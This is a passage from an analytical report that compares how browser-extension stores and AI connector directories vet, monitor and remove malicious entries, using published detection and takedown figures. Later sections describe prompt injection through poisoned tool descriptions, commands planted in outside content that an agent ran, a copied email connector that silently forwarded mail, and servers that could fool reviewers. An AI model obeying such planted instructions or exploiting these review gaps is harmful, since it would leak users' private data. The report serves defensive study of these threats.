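| Comparison of updates | A sudden change in the code | Gradual changes, and changes on the publisher's server |
| User reports | Visible nuisances, such as injected advertisements | Silent data theft |
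| Removal from the store | New installations | Copies that users already have |
| Remote disabling | Installed copies of known malware | Data that has already left the computer |

Identity checks help only if a store acts on what it learns. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, counted 30 developers with more than 100 malware extensions each. One developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store. Repeat offenders risk suspension under Google's rules, but Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, found 663 publishers with several takedowns who still listed an extension that closely resembled a banned one.

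Checking a publisher's identity also doesn't show whether the code is safe. Microsoft's VS Code marketplace lets publishers verify that they control a web domain and scans every submission for viruses, but it still listed the suspicious extensions that Edirimannage and colleagues found.

An extension can carry malicious code that it doesn't yet have permission to run. Hsu and colleagues found that an extension called G-Eye had the same code as a malicious cryptocurrency wallet, but lacked two permissions that the malicious part needed. Its developer could activate that part by adding the permissions, without changing the code. A store therefore has to compare the code and the permissions of successive versions.

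Chrome's reviewers look more closely at extensions that request access to every website, but attackers can avoid this scrutiny by listing many sites individually. A quarter of the malware extensions listed at least 198 separate addresses, and national versions of Google's site were among the most common. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the developers did this to avoid closer review, although one family of 1,130 near-identical extensions accounts for part of the pattern.

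Users seldom notice a problem. About half of the malware extensions had no ratings, and the others had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for benign extensions.

Removing an extension from the store also doesn't always stop it from running. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, a developer usually gets 7 to 30 days to correct a minor violation. For a more serious one, Google removes the listing at once, but installed copies keep working for several weeks before Chrome disables them, and users can turn them back on. Chrome disables malware immediately and permanently. However, Moreno and colleagues found that if the publisher withdraws an extension before Google identifies it as malware, the listing disappears but the malware keeps running on users' computers.

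### How Chrome and Mozilla changed their reviews

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes two checks before release. Machine-learning systems look for violations and suspicious behaviour, then a staff member examines the extension's images, description and public policies. Depending on the results, reviewers may also study the code in depth. The routine human check therefore covers the listing more than the code. Google's *Check on your review status* describes manual review as necessary only in some cases, so it is unclear whether a person looks at every submission.

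New developers, new extensions, dangerous permissions and large code changes can all prompt a closer review. All submissions go through the same system, regardless of how many users the extension has. Google also periodically re-examines published extensions and compares what they do with their stated purpose.

Mozilla originally had people review listed extensions before release, but developers could also distribute Firefox extensions from their own websites. In 2015, Mozilla decided to require its signature on those as well. Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015) scheduled warnings about unsigned extensions for the second quarter of that year, but Mozilla later changed the timetable. Its *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) acknowledged that many developers objected to the extra work and to giving one organization so much control.

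Mozilla automatically signed extensions distributed outside its store and reviewed them afterwards at its discretion, so an extension could have a signature without anyone having read its code. Signing ensured that Mozilla knew about each extension and that nobody could alter the file unnoticed, but Mozilla could still sign a harmful extension.

Human review before release kept some developers waiting. In one month of early 2017, Mozilla reviewed 1,132 submissions to its store, finishing 83% within five days but taking more than ten days on 15%. In September, Mozilla (2017) began publishing extensions built on its new WebExtensions interfaces shortly after upload, following an automated check. Human reviewers would examine them later, starting with those whose code and other details suggested the most risk.

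Mozilla has since restored human review before approval for some extensions. A developer in the support thread *AMO review changes to high impact extensions* quoted a rule requiring it for any extension with "a significantly large number of users". Mozilla also promotes a small set of Recommended extensions, which its reviewers examine more fully than the rest. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* require any developer who submits compressed or machine-generated code to supply the original source and build instructions. A reviewer can then read the source and confirm that it produces the file users will install.

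Google's published criteria for directing human attention concern the developer, the permissions and the code, while Mozilla's also include the number of people an error could harm.

### Share caught before release

The best figures on submissions are in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015), by Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues at Google. The paper describes WebEval, the system that screened extensions for Chrome's store. WebEval analysed each extension's code and its behaviour when running, and Google retrained its model daily as reviewers confirmed new cases.

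Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. Jagpal and colleagues reported a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. That is a strong result, but the detection rate leaves out any malicious extension that nobody ever identified.

Removal counts are even less informative by themselves. Suppose one store receives 100 malicious extensions and removes 90, while another receives 1,000 and removes 200. The second store removes more but misses 800, while the first misses 10. Removals can also rise because of a new rule. In June 2021, Google banned publishers from listing many extensions with nearly the same function, and gave wallpaper extensions as an example. Removing such extensions is little evidence of how well the store detects spyware.

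A second, independent search makes an estimate possible. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations:

**estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C***

The estimated total number of malicious extensions is *A* × *B* / *C*, where *A* is the number the store found, *B* is the number outsiders found, and *C* is the number on both lists. If the store found 900, outsiders found 100 and 60 were on both lists, the estimated total is 900 × 100 / 60 = 1,500, so the store caught about 60%. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the store and outsiders both tend to find the most obvious malware, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

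Website operators can provide such a second search because they can see what extensions do to their pages. *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, by DeKoven, Savage and colleagues, describes how Facebook identified more than 1,700 malicious extensions in six weeks. Facebook would mainly see extensions that interfered with its own site, and an estimate for Chrome's store would also require knowing which of them Google had already found.

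Outside researchers have also found malicious extensions that the store missed. Naked Security's *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off* reported that more than 500 extensions had been stealing browsing data and generating fraudulent ad clicks, affecting millions of users. This was a large failure, but the failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of extensions.

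Antimalware software is a poor second check on extensions. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that combines many antimalware engines, for all 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. At least one engine flagged 83 of them, or about 1%. But 95% had never been uploaded, so no engine there had examined those exact files. Of the 270 that had been uploaded, engines flagged 31%. The 1% figure is therefore low mostly because so few of the files had been uploaded.

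Google's labels aren't a perfect standard either. Moreno and colleagues manually inspected 90 extensions that Google had labeled as malware, that were missing from VirusTotal, and that had at least 100,000 installations. They found no clear reason for the label in 29. Others were plainly harmful, including 12 that downloaded a hidden script to report every page visited by users in the United States and four that stole Facebook login tokens.

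Submitting test extensions avoids the problem of the unknown total, because the testers know how many they submitted. Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025*, built nine kinds of malicious extension, including a keylogger, a cookie thief and one that secretly turns on the camera, and submitted samples to both stores. Automated scans flagged extensions with excessive permissions or obscured code, but some that imitated useful tools and delayed their harmful behaviour got through.

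The results table in the study marks all nine kinds as "successfully published" at Mozilla and only one at Chrome. This looks like a decisive win for Chrome, but the evidence is thinner than it appears. Many entries include a condition, such as success "if marketed as" a tool for studying browsing habits, which reads more like a prediction than a result. The text identifies only three live listings:

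- On Mozilla's store, a to-do list that inserted advertisements.
- Also on Mozilla's store, a 25-minute timer that automatically liked YouTube videos.
- On Chrome's store, a display of time spent on YouTube that also liked videos.

Three listings show that both stores can miss disguised misbehaviour, but they cannot be used to compare the stores' catch rates. Mozilla may also publish an extension before a person reviews it, so publication tests its automated check more than its whole review regime. A better test would submit the same set of harmless imitations to both stores, record every rejection, and keep the listings up long enough for later reviews to find them.

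### Time to removal

Malware that gets past the first checks often stays listed for months. Hsu and colleagues studied daily records of Chrome's store from July 2020 to May 2023, covering 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware and 15,404 for other policy violations. The malware extensions stayed listed for an average of 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years.

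Hsu and colleagues treat these times as minimums, since an extension may have been harmful before its last update. Some could also be too long, because an extension that downloads code from its publisher's server can turn malicious without an update, and an extension can break a rule that Google introduced years after the extension was released.

Moreno and colleagues followed the store from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions, along with the labels Google gave those it removed. They measured the time from the release of the offending version to its removal.

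| Google's label | Median time listed |
|---|---|
| Malware | 282 days |
| Minor policy violation | 443 days |
| Policy violation | 743 days |

Google took down only 4% of the extensions within a week of release and 13% within a month. Jagpal and colleagues reported 25 minutes, but the two studies observed different groups of extensions. Google's researchers could see every submission, including those the store rejected or removed almost at once, while a program that visits the store once a day misses most extensions that last only minutes. Both findings can be true if Google stops many malicious extensions at the start and takes a long time to find the others.

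The labels are inconsistent, which weakens the comparison between categories. In one family of about 2,500 nearly identical wallpaper extensions, Google labelled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor violations. Moreno and colleagues examined a random sample and found no meaningful differences in behaviour.

They also asked whether Google learns from its own takedowns. Their program, SimExt, groups extensions with similar settings and behaviour. It found 6,444 groups in which Google had taken down at least one extension. Of the 100,957 extensions in these groups, Google had taken down 72,699, developers had withdrawn 11,237, and 17,021 were still available.

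Moreno and colleagues took the earliest offending extension in each group and counted the similar ones published later, which made up 86% of all extensions in the groups. They concluded that Google does not adequately use its past decisions to block new copies.

The 86% may overstate how often Google failed to learn from takedowns. Only copies published after a group's first takedown show that failure, and the study does not clearly separate them from earlier copies. The groups average almost 16 members. If a developer released 16 copies in a row and Google removed them all on the same day, 15 of the 16, or 94%, could count as later copies even though Google had no earlier takedown to learn from.

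SimExt was right on about 83% of 220 test pairs, and it can group unrelated extensions that have very little code. New-tab pages, mainly with themed wallpapers, made up 83% of the extensions in the 65 largest groups, so most of the matches are not dangerous malware. The 17,021 available extensions are therefore candidates for review, not confirmed violations.

A small case from Hsu and colleagues is more direct evidence. Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical background script, and Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023. None of the three had changed during that time. A search for matching code after the first removal would have found the other two immediately.

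Stores are even slower to act on unintentional security flaws. Researchers reported a set of vulnerable extensions in 2021, and half were still listed and vulnerable two years later. Review that looks for malice does little about flaws that well-meaning developers never fix.

By this measure, Chrome's regime worked poorly on harmful extensions that its first checks missed. Comparing new and existing listings with each extension it takes down would be a simple improvement, provided that people check the matches. Someone can copy an honest extension's code, and if the copy is taken down, automatic removal of matches would punish the original developer.

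### Users exposed

An extension store can catch 99% of malicious extensions and still miss the few that cause most of the harm. In the study by Jagpal and colleagues, fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection, about 1% of the malware detected. They infected over 50 million Chrome users, an average of more than 500,000 per extension.

In Hsu and colleagues' data, malware extensions had 280 million users, extensions that violated other policies had 63 million, and those with known security flaws had 3 million. The total of 346 million isn't a count of people, because someone with three harmful extensions is counted three times. A quarter of the malware extensions had more than 5,000 users, while most extensions of every kind had very few.

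Quick removal does not always keep exposure low. Moreno and colleagues found a family of about 1,200 new-tab extensions that lasted only two months in the store but had more than 150 million users in total. Google classed nearly all of them as minor violations, so this was less serious than 150 million malware infections.

Google's account of its record is more favourable. In June 2024, it reported that less than 1% of that year's installations from the store had included malware, and credited its review process with stopping the "overwhelming majority" of bad extensions before release. Even if the percentage is accurate, it could represent many people. Google did not state the number of installations, but 1% of 500 million, for example, would be 5 million.

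The figure may also be too low because Google gave it less than six months into 2024, when it could count only the malware it had already found. Half of the malware in Moreno and colleagues' study had stayed listed for more than nine months, so Google's total would have missed some of the infected installations from early that year.

Browsers normally install extension updates automatically, so a malicious update can expose all of an extension's users at once. In 2024, attackers used phishing to take over a developer account at the security company Cyberhaven. They published a version of its Chrome extension that stole Facebook access tokens and got around two-factor authentication, according to Singh and colleagues, who do not say how many users were affected. Singh and colleagues also list The Great Suspender, a tool for pausing unused browser tabs, which injected data-stealing code in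 2021.

An honest developer may also sell an extension to someone who then misuses it. Either way, the new version comes from the correct account and can receive a valid signature, so identity checks and signing offer little protection. Ratings reflect the years before the extension became malicious. If the malicious version needs no new permissions, checking for added permissions won't detect it either.

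Comparing an update's code with the previous version is more promising. Moreno and colleagues describe an earlier research method that groups updates by how their calls to browser functions changed, so that reviewers can recognize a pattern from a previous attack. A store could hold an update for review if, for instance, a calculator extension began reading login cookies. The same comparison could have caught the line added to the copied Postmark connector, but it would not detect a change made only on the publisher's server.

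### The burden on honest developers

Holding updates for review also delays repairs. In April, Benz (2026) apologized in *PSA* on behalf of Chrome's store for long waits and attributed them to a surge in new extensions. One developer with more than 200,000 installations a month expected to wait 28 days to release a bug fix. Another developer's extension, which had 600,000 users, stopped working properly after a browser change, and the fix had been waiting for a week. Benz advised developers to submit important updates early, but they can't do that for fixes to bugs they haven't found yet.

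These complaints come from the developers with the most reason to post, so they cannot be used to estimate a typical waiting time. They do show that slow review can harm users as well as developers, because security fixes wait in the same queue and the vulnerable version stays in use until the fix is approved.

Several developers asked Google to give priority to established extensions or to sell faster reviews. Either change would help honest companies, but it would also help an attacker who had taken over one of their accounts. Developers also wanted to see their place in the queue, but a member of Google's team replied that this could show attackers how long reviewers were spending on their submissions.

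Unexplained decisions are another burden. Digital Trends reported in 2020 that hundreds of developers were complaining about rejections and removals they didn't understand. Google now tells developers which policy they broke in ordinary cases, but deliberately gives no details about malware decisions. This keeps attackers from learning how to avoid detection, but it also gives wrongly accused developers little to respond to in an appeal.

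According to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026), Google had brought review times back to expected levels by August 2026. The store now tests whether an extension installs correctly before the developer submits it, so developers no longer lose their place in the queue over some errors. Google also set a default limit of two extensions per publisher, but developers can keep those they have already published and request a higher limit.

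The limit should make mass copying harder. Moreno and colleagues' 65 largest groups contained about 44,000 extensions from 6,200 publishers, an average of seven per publisher. At two per account, the same number of extensions would have required about 22,000 accounts. The limit does not address the risk of a single popular extension turning malicious.

Mozilla's practice of publishing most extensions quickly but reviewing popular ones before publication fits that danger better. A new extension has no users, so a later human check can still prevent most of the harm if it happens before the extension becomes popular. A bad update to a popular extension can reach everyone before any later check. Reviewing these updates first makes honest developers with many users wait longer for fixes, so the policy also needs a fast route for urgent repairs in which a reviewer still compares the new version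 with the old one. None of the studies of Chrome's store tests this policy, and the small experiment by Singh and colleagues does not measure its effect on the most popular extensions.

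## How connector directories review their entries

A connector directory has less to inspect than an extension store. Chrome's reviewers receive the code that users will run, but the developer of a remote connector submits a web address, and reviewers see only the tools that the server offers on the day they connect. In late 2026, the directories differed most in how they handled changes made after review.

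### The rules in late 2026

The official MCP Registry checks its entries the least. Publishers must use a GitHub account, a domain record or a website to prove that they control the name they publish under. The registry leaves the scanning of server code to others, such as marketplaces that reuse its listings. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A change to a connector's tools can't prompt a new check, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

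Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a remote connector to Anthropic's directory without proving that they own the connector's domain. After an automatic scan for policy violations, the connector normally goes live with a "Community" label. Anthropic selects some connectors that look especially useful and gives them a "Verified" review, in which staff test each tool. Anthropic warns users that this review is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

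The rules for tool design are stricter. Anthropic rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions, tell Claude to call tools the user didn't request, or interfere with its use of other tools. It also rejects any tool that can either read or write depending on an input field, so a publisher has to list write actions separately. Anthropic bans connectors that transfer money.

Developers can change a listed connector's tools without resubmitting it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude picks up new tools at the next connection. Anthropic promises ongoing reviews in its directory policy, but the directory's terms don't require it to monitor entries. Anthropic can retest or remove an entry at any time.

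Anthropic also lists plugins, which are bundles of skills and connectors. A connector that runs on the user's computer can enter the directory only as part of a plugin. Anthropic rescans a plugin whenever its developer publishes new files, and keeps offering the last approved version if the new one fails.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires connector publishers to verify their identity as a person or business and prove that they control the server's domain. They must also supply a test account, five requests that the connector should handle and three that it should decline. OpenAI scans the tools automatically, and its review team tests them using the account and requests.

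OpenAI scans the server daily after publication. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its approved description and input format until the new version passes. OpenAI can remove an entry at any time without notice, but publishers can appeal.

Microsoft has two schemes. In the one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, Microsoft accepts only verified publishers that own or control the server. Under the rules as of February 2026, reviewers test every tool by hand and try adversarial cases on those that act on user data. Publishers must resubmit a connector when they add tools or make significant changes. Microsoft also monitors certified connectors and can take corrective action.

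That resubmission rule may depend on publishers' cooperation. Microsoft's presentation *MCP or not to MCP* notes that Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, needs no update when a server adds or removes a tool.

The other scheme covers connectors in the Windows 11 registry. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that these connectors would need signed code, declared privileges, security tests of their exposed interfaces, and tool definitions that cannot change while the server runs. The signature also lets Microsoft revoke a connector.

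Google was still opening its directory to outsiders. In October, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced a platform for developers to manage apps for Gemini and Google Search. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reported that the preview began with US developers and that the two products already had more than 50 connected apps. Google's *Browse Extensions* lists third-party extensions for its command-line agent from public repositories, with a notice that Google does not vet them, so users have to inspect the code themselves.

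Some open marketplaces for skills display automated audits. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-verifier* (2026) gives one skill a "Pass" and a risk level of "Safe", while noting that the skill downloads outside packages, runs shell commands and asks for an access key. The audit explains why each behavior is acceptable for that skill. Those three behaviors might matter more than the grade to a user whose agent also reads strangers' email.

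### What reviewers cannot see

OpenAI's daily scan covers tool definitions, but tool calls still go to the publisher's live server. OpenAI doesn't keep a copy of that server's code, and it tells developers that server changes take effect before a scan can find them. A malicious server could also recognise the reviewer's test account and work as advertised only for that account.

Reviewers also have to judge ordinary language as if it were code, because the model may act on it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 910 skills had risky installation commands in the instructions that the model reads, compared with 40 that had them in their installation scripts. A scanner that checked only the scripts would miss most of these commands.

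A reviewer doesn't know which other connectors a user has. Anthropic's ban on interfering with other tools addresses malicious descriptions, which a reviewer can recognise from the text, but it doesn't prevent a legitimate mail reader from completing a dangerous flow with the user's existing file store and message sender.

### The copied Postmark connector

The fake Postmark connector that Koi exposed in September 2025 is a good test of these rules because it began copying users' email to its publisher only in its sixteenth version. Users may have received that version without doing anything. Zhao and colleagues point out in their study of malicious servers that a connector's launch settings can make the host install the newest package every time it starts.

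The table estimates what would have happened if the publisher had submitted the connector to each directory, as a remote server where the directory requires one.

| Directory | Caught at first listing? | Caught when the hidden copy appeared? | Response after Koi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | No, if the publisher used a name it controlled | No | Remove the listing |
| Anthropic, remote connector | Only if someone noticed that the publisher wasn't Postmark | No | Remove the listing |
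| Anthropic, bundle | Only if someone noticed that the publisher wasn't Postmark | Possibly, if the bundle contained the code | Remove the listing |
| OpenAI | Possibly, through identity and domain checks | No, because the tool definitions had not changed | Remove the entry |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Probably, because the publisher didn't own the service | Only if monitoring detected it | Take corrective action |
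| Windows 11 | Probably not | No, because the tool definitions had not changed | Revoke the signature |

The best chance of stopping this connector was when it was first listed, while its code was still harmless. Microsoft's Copilot rules would have excluded the publisher because it didn't own the email service. OpenAI's domain check is weaker because a copycat can prove control of its own domain, but the listing would have shown a verified name other than Postmark's. Neither check would help if an attacker took over Postmark's own account.

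Catching the sixteenth version would have required inspecting its code or what it sent. Anthropic's scan of a bundle could examine the added line if the bundle contained the server's code. But if the bundle contained only a command to fetch the latest package from npm, its files would not change, so there would be nothing new to scan.

The connector would also have passed an ordinary functional test, because the email still reached the right person. To catch the problem, a tester would have had to inspect the full list of recipients that the connector passed to the email service. Even with a daily check of that list, a day's mail could have leaked before anyone noticed, which was thousands of messages by Koi's estimate.

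### How accurate are the scanners?

Most of these directories rely on automated scans, at least for updates. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It was built to examine tool descriptions and flows between tools, and mostly did not analyze the servers' code.

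Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code and configuration, did better. It detected all ten servers with malicious start-up code and seven of the ten with malicious code inside a tool, the category closest to the fake Postmark connector. It detected only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten whose tools returned malicious text.

Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. Zhao and colleagues considered this expensive, but one scan of all 14,353 servers in Kraishan's registry study would cost only about $7,200. The results also varied between runs, which is a bigger problem.

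Every server in the test was malicious, so the test could not measure false alarms. The researchers also assembled the servers from a small stock of parts, including seven pieces of malicious start-up code, so ten detections in one category may represent fewer than ten different attacks. AI-Infra-Guard used GPT-4o, and a newer model might perform better.

The false-alarm rates come from a November 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who scanned all 48,682 skills that the public registry ClawHub held in March 2026. Two researchers then checked the results by hand, including all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors. The researchers were looking for honest mistakes by skill authors, so their figures don't show how often a scanner would catch deliberate theft.

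| What the scan looked for | Skills flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation section that downloads a script and runs it at once | 202 | 192 | 95.0% |
| Dependency with a known flaw, in a package the skill uses | 1,419 | 627 | 44.2% |
| Text from the agent that can run as a command or code | 848 | 315 | 37.1% |
| Passwords or keys printed in the output | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |
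| Dependency flaw that the agent's input can reach | 1,419 | 47 | 3.3% |

The scan recognised fixed phrases accurately but was poor at tracing where data came from. A directory that blocked every flagged skill would mostly block honest authors. These figures cover only what the scan flagged. The researchers estimated that the first filter kept about 89% of skills with flaws in their own code, but they could not fully measure what later stages missed.

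A language model was unreliable at telling real code flaws from false alarms. When Li and colleagues gave it the lines around each suspected flaw, it recognised 90.5% of the real flaws, but 40% of the cases it called real were false alarms. When it had the whole function to read, false alarms fell to about a third of the cases it called real, but it missed about 115 of the 315 real flaws. Two human experts also disagreed on 30 of 150 code cases before discussing them, and the labelling took about two person-months in total. A registry of this size could do that once, but not for every update.

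Checking for outdated dependencies at submission would be worthwhile. About half of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies the team could identify used a version with a known flaw. In 78.3% of those skills, at least one flaw was already public when the skill was published. After six months, skill authors had upgraded or removed the faulty dependency in only 1.7% of cases, although they had released new versions of 55% of the affected skills. Since attackers can reach few of these flaws, a directory should rank them below flaws in the skill's own code.

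Li and colleagues also ran 200 of the flagged skills with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and planted commands in outside content that the agent read. The planted command ran for 97 of them. In 95 of those cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line, so the command ran before the skill started.

The human reviewers had confirmed a code flaw in only 41 of the 97 skills, so a directory that removed all 41 would have left 56 through which the attack still worked. Changing the host was more effective against this attack. When the researchers stopped the agent from passing inputs through a command shell, the planted command ran for only 10 of the 97 skills.

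### Extension controls that transfer

Pinning descriptions would work well for other directories and hosts, which can store each tool's approved description and reject any changed version until someone has checked it. OpenAI does this by holding updates, which would at least delay an attack like the one in Microsoft's invoice scenario, where a developer adds an instruction after approval. Pinning does not cover a tool's code or the text it returns.

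Requiring developers to resubmit apps can delay fixes. According to a rule quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, OpenAI previously locked tool names and descriptions until the developer resubmitted the app. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, developers complained that fixes were stuck for weeks, much as Chrome's developers did. Automated checks of each tool are faster, but the scanners they rely on can miss most poisoned descriptions.

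Asking users for consent again also works for connectors, if the host does it only for changes that matter. Claude can run a tool marked as read-only without asking each time, so a developer who adds such a tool can extend what the agent does without the user noticing. A host could keep new tools off until the user accepts them, but asking about every rewording of a tool's description would probably teach users to approve without reading.

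Comparing updates works for anything that arrives as a package, including skills, bundles and local connectors. Comparing new entries with those already removed would also help, as the research on Chrome's store suggested. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills, about a fifth of which included copies by different authors. For a remote connector, a directory can compare only the definitions and the results of test calls. Varying the test accounts would make them harder for a server to recognise.

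Anthropic gives its closest review to connectors that seem highly useful, much as Mozilla focuses on popular extensions. This protects many users, but a little-known connector that reads private files and sends messages could do more damage to each of its users. A better rule for directories would require human review of any connector that is popular or whose tools can both read private data and send it out.

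Remote connectors should be easier to disable centrally than extensions. Anthropic measures calls to directory connectors at a proxy it runs, so it could block a malicious connector there for many users at once. Removing the listing is less effective, because anyone who knows the server's address can still add it as a custom connector.

When a provider moves its server and its listing changes, Anthropic leaves existing users on the old address until they reconnect. This becomes dangerous if the provider later lets the old domain expire. A host could reduce the risk by asking users to switch to the new address when a listing changes, after confirming that the same publisher controls both addresses.

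### What the host can calculate at installation

Unlike a directory, the host knows which connectors the user already has. It could calculate a new connector's marginal attack surface just before the user approves it, the point at which Claude already shows a reminder about Community connectors. The calculation would take five steps:

1. The host fetches the new connector's tool list and keeps it out of the model's context.
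2. It labels each tool as untrusted-input, private-data, outbound or destructive, using more than one label where necessary.
3. It counts the dangerous flows with and without the connector, leaving out any that an enforced rule blocks.
4. It shows the user the increase and the most harmful new flow, and offers safer settings.
5. It stores the tool definitions, repeats the calculation when they change, and asks again if the change adds a flow.

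For data leaks, the third step uses the earlier formula twice:

**increase = (*u* + *u*′) × (*p* + *p*′) × (*x* + *x*′) − *u* × *p* × *x***

As before, *u*, *p* and *x* are the numbers of the user's existing tools of each kind, and *u*′, *p*′ and *x*′ are the numbers the new connector adds. The host does the same for destructive flows, using untrusted-input and destructive tools.

Suppose a user has a tool that reads private notes and a web search tool that both brings in text and sends out queries. Together, these tools create one possible leak. The user now wants to add a chat connector with one tool for reading messages, which are private and come from other people, and one for sending them.

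| Way of adding the chat connector | Leaks possible in total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools, in the same session | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 7 |
| Reading only, in the same session | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Sending only, in the same session | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Both tools, in a separate session | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Reading only, in a separate session | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |

A user who only wants summaries of the chat could choose the last option without adding any leaks. If the user doesn't trust the publisher, the connector's descriptions count as one more untrusted input, and adding both tools to the same session would allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 leaks, 11 more than before.

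Labelling is the weakest step. OpenAI tells developers to mark a tool as in contact with the outside world if it uses the public internet, but not if it stays within a private account. A tool that reads the user's mailbox could therefore be marked as having no outside contact, even though any stranger can email the user. Directories could have reviewers assign the missing labels, then publish them with each tool's definition. Until they do, a cautious host would give an unfamiliar tool every label that its description doesn't rule out.

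The host must also account for permissions that connectors share. In a preview of Windows, local connectors run in a separate session that has internet access but can't read the user's files by default. Microsoft grants file access to the host, not to the connector that requests it, so one approval covers every connector the host uses. Suppose a user has five such connectors and approves file access for a sixth. The number of connectors whose own code could read those files and send them out rises from zero to six. An approval message that named only the new connector would omit the other five, so the host has to recalculate for the whole set.
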